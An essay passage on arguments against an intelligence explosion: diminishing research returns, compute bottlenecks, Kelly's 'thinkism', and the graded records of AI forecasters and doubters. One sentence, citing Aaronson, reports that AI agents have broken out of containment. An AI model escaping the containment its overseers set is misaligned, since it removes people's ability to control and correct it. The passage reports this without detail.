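Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a similar objection in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and that getting the software means understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these would succeed by 2045, mainly because of a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about a system like the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They added that scientific understanding, unlike chip speed, advances irregularly.

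Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as the brain looks, because the genome that specifies it is small. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, of which about half concern the brain. The brain's trillions of connections must then come mostly from repeated patterns and from learning.

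This limits how long the design is, but not how hard it is to find or understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, but programmers needed decades to write a program that could beat the best players. A better answer to Allen and Greaves is that engineers can build a system without understanding it in detail. They write a fairly short learning procedure, and training sets billions of numbers that nobody can fully explain. The models that proved open conjectures in 2026 came from this process, not from a theory of the brain. The complexity brake may still apply to mind uploading, which requires a correct account of how neurons behave.

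AI Impacts complained that the argument contains no measurements, which makes it hard to tell whether progress would be slow enough to miss a particular date. Suppose the first level of understanding takes a year and each further level takes twice as long as the one before. Five levels then take 31 years, ten take about a thousand, and twenty take about a million, even though no single level is impossible. But if better tools also double researchers' speed at each new level, twenty levels take only twenty years. Whether the brake matters therefore depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of the work, both of which economists have measured.

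### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published the best-known measurements. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose to eighteen times its 1971 level, doubling about every ten years.

Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

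He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. People catch the easy fish first, and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from who works on it. Even a slow decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad uses the chip figures against a model that Bostrom published in 2014. In the model, a machine's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that improvement gets easier as machines get better. Intelligence in his model then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. But the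 effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad is right that improvement was getting harder, so nobody can infer from this record that it gets easier.

Thorstad's argument that faster hardware brings only modest gains in intelligence is weaker. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, yet hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But as Ord points out, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, nobody can say which measure is the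 right one.

One commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided AI can do most of the work and extra output can pay for more AI workers. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He lists them among five reasons for doubt and asks for a strong argument on the other side. Any such argument has to show that the AI workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of further progress.

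### The research equation

Economists describe that race with the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

- **A** is the level of technology, and dA/dt is again the speed at which it rises. For AI software, A can mean how much research a given amount of computing power can do.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** describes how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work.
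- **β** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage growth that a fixed team achieves halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Now suppose AI does all the research. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs them. The equation becomes

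dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

As in the simpler equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth is faster than exponential only if the exponent of A is above 1, which here means λ must be greater than β.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out a case in which progress accelerates. They average estimates from three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the current rate for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, so the first three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

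Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although economists usually assume λ is at most 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that the level of technology has no natural unit, so historical data give the ratio of λ to β more reliably than either number alone. The second row of the table keeps Chan and colleagues' ratio but sets λ to 1. The last row shows a case below the line, with a ratio of 0.83 estimated from computer chess. Every row starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

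| λ | β | λ/β | Nine doublings (512-fold) | Twenty doublings (a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 5.7 years | 29 years |

In the last row, progress keeps slowing and there is no explosion, but software still becomes a million times as efficient within three decades if nothing else limits it. Diminishing returns this strong are a serious objection to forecasts of a singularity within two years, but only a weak objection to forecasts of one by the end of the century.

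The same reasoning changes how to read Bloom's figures. While growth is steady, λ/β equals the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. The ratio is therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. There was still no explosion, because better chips did not automatically produce more chip designers.

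There are good reasons not to apply the ratio of 5 directly to AI. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the ratio for labour alone is lower. Each new generation of chips also needs expensive factories. But Thorstad's best example shows only that ideas get harder to find, not that the difficulty grows too fast for researchers whose numbers increase with each improvement.

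### The best current estimates

For AI software, estimates of λ/β lie on both sides of 1, as Tadepalli's comparison shows:

| What researchers measured | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI efficiency, mainly the computing needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

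The vision and language figures come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Chan and colleagues explain why the true ratio could be higher or lower. Computing power grew rapidly in the years that the data cover, so some gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers, which is a rough method.

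The last row of the table is Tadepalli's own estimate, which covers only half of his test. He objects that in the usual equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the work that AI gets out of each chip, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Capability gains alone would leave the same chips to cover more and more tasks.

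On Tadepalli's central estimates, the capability condition is easily met, with a ratio of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The efficiency condition is barely met. Doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow down if that figure were below 2. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and only efficiency fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The results do show that the historical data cannot settle the question, and he calculates that better measurements of efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

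These ratios describe what would happen if past trends continued and do not show that an explosion is under way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

### What thinking alone cannot speed up

Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, accepts that machines more intelligent than people may well exist by 2045, but denies that much would happen the next day. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later has a device that can build better nanotechnology. He calls the mistake "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argues that a physicist a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider, and that greater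 intelligence would not speed up a cell's metabolism.

Bottlenecks can keep progress slow even when most of a process speeds up. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients, making the design instant would still leave eight years of testing.

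But intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If one drug in ten passes its trials, a machine that always picked the right one would produce ten times as many working drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial still took eight years. A commenter on Kelly's essay added that scientists increasingly experiment on detailed computer models, where thinking and testing are the same thing. Kelly had already argued that people must check such models against the real world at the real world's speed. The history of protein research supports both sides. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes instead of months, but it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

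Kelly's objection is strongest against quick cures for ageing and quick molecular assemblers. It is much weaker against an intelligence explosion in software, because experiments on AI programs run on computers. But Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can still take three months or more, which limits how short the generation time in Ord's analysis can be. Developers can shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time either method can save.

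### The dispute over computing power

Even quick experiments on AI programs need chips. If AI research needs both ideas and experiments, a sudden abundance of AI researchers might leave most of them waiting for computers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the result, however much there is of the other, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

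In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first method gave σ = 2.58, which means thinking can replace computing quite easily. In that case, an explosion is possible if λ exceeds β, as before.

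In their second method, Whitfill and Wu assumed that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that such experiments get more expensive as models grow. This gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ really is below 1, adding AI researchers to a fixed supply of chips could produce an explosion only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

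The data are too limited to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Under the second method, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They admit that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

One reply to the second method is that better software also lets each experiment use less compute. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so neither delays the other. This works if experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to keep pace with the largest training runs, which become more ambitious as software improves. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody outside the companies has the data to say which is true. Developers can already predict some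 results of large runs from small ones, but a fixed saving would not be enough, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responded to an argument by Epoch AI, a research group, that if computing and thinking are complements, any acceleration must end when computing runs short. The usual formula for research output is

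(γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power and L is labour, both set to 1 at the start, and γ is computing's initial share in producing results. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when the two are complements. In that case, output levels off at γ^(1/ρ) as L grows without limit. With γ = ½ and ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times the starting level. Forethought likewise gives a maximum speed-up of about thirty for that value of ρ.

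At thirty times the present pace, ten years of software progress would take four months. The maximum speedup also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If γ is ¼ instead of ½, it rises to 1,024, and if γ is ¾, it falls to about 4. With γ = ½ and ρ = −1, it is only 2. A shortage of computing power could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion, or stop one only after an enormous acceleration. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, even though its model holds computing power for experiments constant.

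People can also build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for greater chip production alone. All three figures are judgements. The feedback loops that seem most likely to continue are the ones that depend on factories, so Kelly's objection about calendar time applies fully to them.

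A richer economy could strengthen the slower loops by paying for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in their simulation became infinite within six years. The economists Trammell and Korinek are more cautious. They think automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one unless production is automated too.

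Forecasters can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect drastic change. In a podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said they found an intelligence explosion implausible and expected the decisive advances in 2045 or later. But they also expected the economy to eventually double every year or two.

### When a delay becomes a plateau

In the research equation, diminishing returns alone never stop progress completely, but they can slow it almost to a halt. Suppose β is 1, the number of human researchers and the supply of chips for experiments stay fixed forever, and no AI researchers are added. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, a thousandfold improvement takes about 380 years and a millionfold improvement about 390,000. This result depends on research effort permanently ceasing to grow,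 which is a prediction about investors and governments rather than about the difficulty of AI.

Progress would truly plateau only if something the equation leaves out pushed the speed of improvement to zero at some finite level. A shortage of training data might do this. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, and people cannot demonstrate skills that no person has. Models now learn much of their mathematics and programming by trying many answers and keeping those that pass a check, but Ord warns that progress may level off in fields without a clear check. A machine could then become superhuman at proving theorems while remaining a mediocre negotiator, and further work inside the data centre would do little to improve its negotiating.

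A critic who claims that plateau is permanent would have to show that machines could never get the missing experience, even by working in the world for decades. A permanent plateau below human level is hard to believe, because people learn to negotiate from a few decades of ordinary life. No such example exists above human level, where a lack of good feedback might hold machines back for much longer.

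## How dated forecasts and denials have turned out

Forecasters have predicted dates for superhuman machines since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. The wording of Good's forecast and Moravec's first forecast comes from the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an online catalogue.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
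| Hans Moravec | 1988 | "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 2010 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines will have enough computing power to match the brain | 2020s | Met, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer will pass as human in conversation | 2029 | Open |
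| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity, with machine intelligence a billion times that of all humanity | 2045 | Open |

Good gave his machine little more than even odds, so the miss counts only mildly against him. Someone who had given it a 10% chance would have assigned about 1.8 times as much probability to what happened.

Moravec's forecasts were more accurate when they covered only hardware. In 1998 he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. By 2025 a graphics card that performs that many arithmetic operations a second cost about $2,000. The fastest supercomputer had passed the same figure in 2005, five years before his earlier deadline, but it had nothing like human abilities. Bostrom's 1998 forecast went wrong in the same way, because the hardware arrived on schedule without the software.

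Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has unusually clear terms, because he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Their rules call for judges to interview each candidate for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats. That result is encouraging for Kurzweil, but the test was much easier than the one in the bet.

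The pioneers of AI set even earlier dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. That forecast came true after 39 years, when a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

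### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made more checkable forecasts than anyone else. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the eighteen people who offered to help, nine did. Armstrong gave each of them the statements in a different random order, so that anyone who stopped early would still have rated a random sample. A separate group of volunteers did the same on the website Youtopia.

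Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked every one.

Kurzweil has also graded himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), he told a blogger in January 2010 that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right or nearly right. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and claimed to have got 127 right or nearly right. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu (2022) checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

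| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

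Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He thought even 30% was well above chance, since the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions. But nobody has a good figure for chance here. A fair comparison would use predictions that other well-informed people wrote down in 1999, and Armstrong had none to grade.

The predictions for twenty years ahead did worse than those for ten. The most accurate of the 105 statements for 2019 was that a human underclass would still exist. All the assessors agreed on only five of the statements, and they marked all five false. Those five concerned three-dimensional phone calls, projected images of people that nobody can tell from real people, and artificial touch so good that couples often prefer it to real touch. None of these would break a law of physics.

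One commenter thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had predicted software much more accurately. For example, carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon chips, but automatic captions and translation apps arrived in the few years before 2019.

If Kurzweil is right about what will happen but wrong about when, his scores should rise over time. Another commenter gave a 15% chance that everything comes ten years late, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. The commenter gave a 25% chance that everything takes twice as long as he thinks, in which case most should be true in 2039. That leaves 60% for neither. Grading the same predictions again in those years would test both possibilities, although some may come true for unrelated reasons. For example, the prediction that most meetings would be remote was false in 2019 but came true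 in 2020 because of a pandemic.

### How the marking changes the score

Much of the gap between 7% and 94% comes from choices that have little to do with what happened in the world.

Whether a forecast is marked correct can depend on how the grader interprets words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that displays would project images directly onto people's eyes. When a critic marked this false, he answered that a few such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. But he had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he marked that forecast correct too, because many image sensors used them. IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey that expected such chips to make up about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the chip market, by 2015.

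A forecast that is read loosely can also end up describing something that already existed when it was made. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 and be embedded in clothing and in people's surroundings. The forecast was right if smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, but smartphones were already on sale in 2005.

Kurzweil also counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a few years, because the book gave its dates by decade. This standard is reasonable for judging the broad direction of technology but too lenient for judging timing, since a ten-year forecast that comes true three years late is off by 30%.

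A forecaster's score also depends heavily on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in October, and Armstrong counted 172 in the same pages. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A grader who kept them together would have recorded a single failure. If every prediction makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, someone who marks the claims one by one will report about 70%, and someone who requires all three to be true will report about 34%. One reader who insisted on every part being right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%.

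Predictions may also succeed or fail together. If computers keep getting faster, forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition may all come true for that same reason, and scoring them separately would count one good guess three times.

Luu found that Kurzweil had pushed back a forecast about life expectancy, which is a worse problem than loose marking. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, he had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029.

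Luu also reviewed other futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu attributed to Yegge's deep knowledge of his own field. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. Percentages like Caplan's can mislead, because anyone can get a perfect score by predicting only what is nearly certain. Luu also chose the successful forecasters from memory after everyone on the original list had done badly, so their scores are weak evidence of how common success is.

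### Do forecasters expect to live to see it?

In 1993 MIT researcher Pattie Maes listed people who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and found that their predicted dates matched the years they would turn seventy well. The Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, is the claim that people tend to predict such events for the latest date that is still within their lifetimes.

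Michael Shermer, publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a similar argument in *In the Year 9595*, published in Scientific American in January 2012. He said he distrusts any prophet who expects the biggest event in history to happen in the prophet's own lifetime, and that he would like to hear someone forecast it for the year 7510.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on a much larger set of predictions. Of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of any range. He and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, a ten-year window would have included 20% of them by chance.

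That result is strong evidence against the claim that forecasters date the event near the end of their lives, but it bears less on the looser claim that they expect to live to see it. Good was 84 at the end of 2000, Moravec was 61 for most of 2010, Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030 (he died in 2024), and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045 if he lives that long. All four dates fall within a long human life. But any 40-year-old who expects something within forty years fits the looser claim, whatever the reason. Wishful thinking would be a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it would not be evidence that the forecast is false.

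Another common joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. That is near enough for a researcher to get credit for working on it, but the researcher's career will be nearly over before anyone can check the date. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, which they called weak evidence for this pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that the experts disagreed so much. Forecasts were often fifty years apart, and experts' dates looked no different from those of journalists and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala explained this partly by distinguishing work that mainly needs money and effort, which people can schedule quite well, from work that needs a new idea. Their example of the second was the Riemann hypothesis. They took its great age as a hint that no solution was close, but it was proved 14 years later.

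### The doubters' record

Doubters do well by a simple count. Someone who had said "no" to all 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 would have been right about 65% of them, while Kurzweil was right about 24%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also deserves credit for arguing in 1965 that AI researchers had mistaken early successes for progress towards general intelligence and that their methods would soon stall, as they did in the 1970s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies his critique closely as one of five predictions.

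Doubters who gave dates for recent AI have done much worse. In his column mocking short forecasts, Shermer wrote that machines were "centuries away" from matching human intelligence. Fifteen years later, that forecast looks unlikely to hold, though nobody can judge it wrong without an agreed test for human-level AI. He also joked that the singularity was ten years away and always would be, which no event could refute.

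Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, is the most careful of the doubters. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050, and promised to score them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of these yearly reports. Brooks often predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. For example, he predicted that no driverless taxi service would take people between addresses of their choice, even within part of a big American city, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Other predictions still stand, such as that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

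A "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct at each January review unless the event has already happened too early, so a long run of good marks is weak evidence of skill. Someone who expected driverless taxis in 2100 would have had the same marks as Brooks up to 2023. It is fairer to compare him with people who named earlier dates, and for taxis many of them were also wrong, because companies had promised such services for around 2020.

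Forecasts about mathematics have failed by the widest margin. In December 2024 a survey asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model, building on the work of human mathematicians, solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

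Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, found that other forecasts had also been too cautious, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on political questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much, since things they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

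The rules that hurt Kurzweil also apply here. Mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all rise when models improve, so they are not independent tests of the doubters. Sceptics who expected little effect on employment and economic output by 2026 were right, as Todd acknowledges. The choice of year also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a single year and criticises forecasters for overshooting, and its author saw little to learn from it. Epoch AI adds that someone may expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put human-level AI far away, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Such a person could predict every score correctly and still be decades wrong about when human-level AI arrives.

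### How Aaronson changed his mind

Aaronson stood by his 2008 guess of "many more centuries or millennia" in a podcast with Yudkowsky the following year. He said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his uncertainty was "in the exponent" and it might plausibly take thousands of years. When Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief, Aaronson repeated the claim.

In 2014 it occurred to him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. This might have changed his view, but he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. OpenAI's GPT models later worked in roughly this way. During the pandemic he concluded that a revolution in AI was imminent, and he then spent two years at OpenAI working on safety.

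In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson admitted his error and offered a partial defence. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks larger, which almost no experts had foreseen. Kurzweil had foreseen it, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson couldn't believe they came from a sound method. Aaronson still knew of no principle that would have led him to the right answer.

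His main lesson was about the burden of proof. When he said that AI might take thousands of years, he thought he was expressing ignorance, but he was demanding evidence from people who expected dramatic change and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. He wrote that nobody should use "radical ignorance as an excuse" to assume that little will change.

In the comments under his post, Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 his field thought it understood learning reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible" in the foreseeable future. The theory turned out to be incomplete. Peter Norvig, also in the comments, found Kurzweil's reasoning weak but admitted that Kurzweil's predictions had been better than his own, and said that he leaned more towards Kurzweil as the years passed.

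The physicist Mark Srednicki saw nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close, and noted that ChatGPT couldn't multiply. As a test, he proposed that an AI find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, from elementary facts alone. Less than three years later, Anthropic's models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which describes the primes far more precisely. This didn't meet his test, because the models had learned from more than a century of advanced mathematics, but few people in 2023 would have predicted that such a proof would come so soon.

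In September, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the singularity "*has already started*" and is very unevenly distributed. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and his sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving a Millennium Problem as warning signs, and both had now happened. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. In October and November he reported the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

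Aaronson deserves a lot of credit for revising his view in public, but his new claim that the singularity has "already started" is harder to check than his old one, because it has no test that a sceptic could accept in advance. He takes the warning signs from his memory of what people used to say, not from a dated list. He has changed his mind only about timing. He has thought since at least 2008 that superhuman AI is compatible with physics, which is the part of his view most relevant to the impossibility objection.

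### The denials that people remember

Yudkowsky compared doubts like Aaronson's to earlier doubts about flight and atomic energy. Two cases are famous.

In 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that a machine able to carry one man through the air would need some new metal or some new force. He also argued from sound geometry that larger machines would be harder to keep in the air, because doubling every dimension multiplies wing area by four but weight by eight. But lift also rises with the square of speed, and light petrol engines soon made the necessary speed possible. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, though Wilbur later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years.

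In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". In his experiments he fired particles at nuclei, and so few hit that the apparatus used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus causes others to split. Enrico Fermi's team built a working reactor in 1942.

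People remember these two denials because they failed, so the two cases are weak evidence that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. The academy has been right for 250 years, but few people mention its decision.

Selective memory can make experts' denials seem far less reliable than they are. Suppose experts make a hundred denials and ninety are correct. If people remember half of the false ones but only 1% of the correct ones, they will remember about five false denials and one correct one, and will think that such denials fail five times in six. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* skews the record the other way, because it lists only forecasts of success that have failed or are still open.

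The grounds for a denial are a better guide to whether it is right than its fame is. The academy could rely on long experience with machines, and the law of conservation of energy later explained why it was right. Newcomb and Rutherford argued from the engines and experiments they knew, so a better engine or a different reaction was enough to prove them wrong. Shermer, Brooks and the surveyed researchers denied only that AI would come soon. Their errors therefore don't count against Penrose, who argued from a theorem.

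### Forecasts that moved in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a forecaster. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each man gave AGI an even chance of arriving. The last row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

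| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (before December) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
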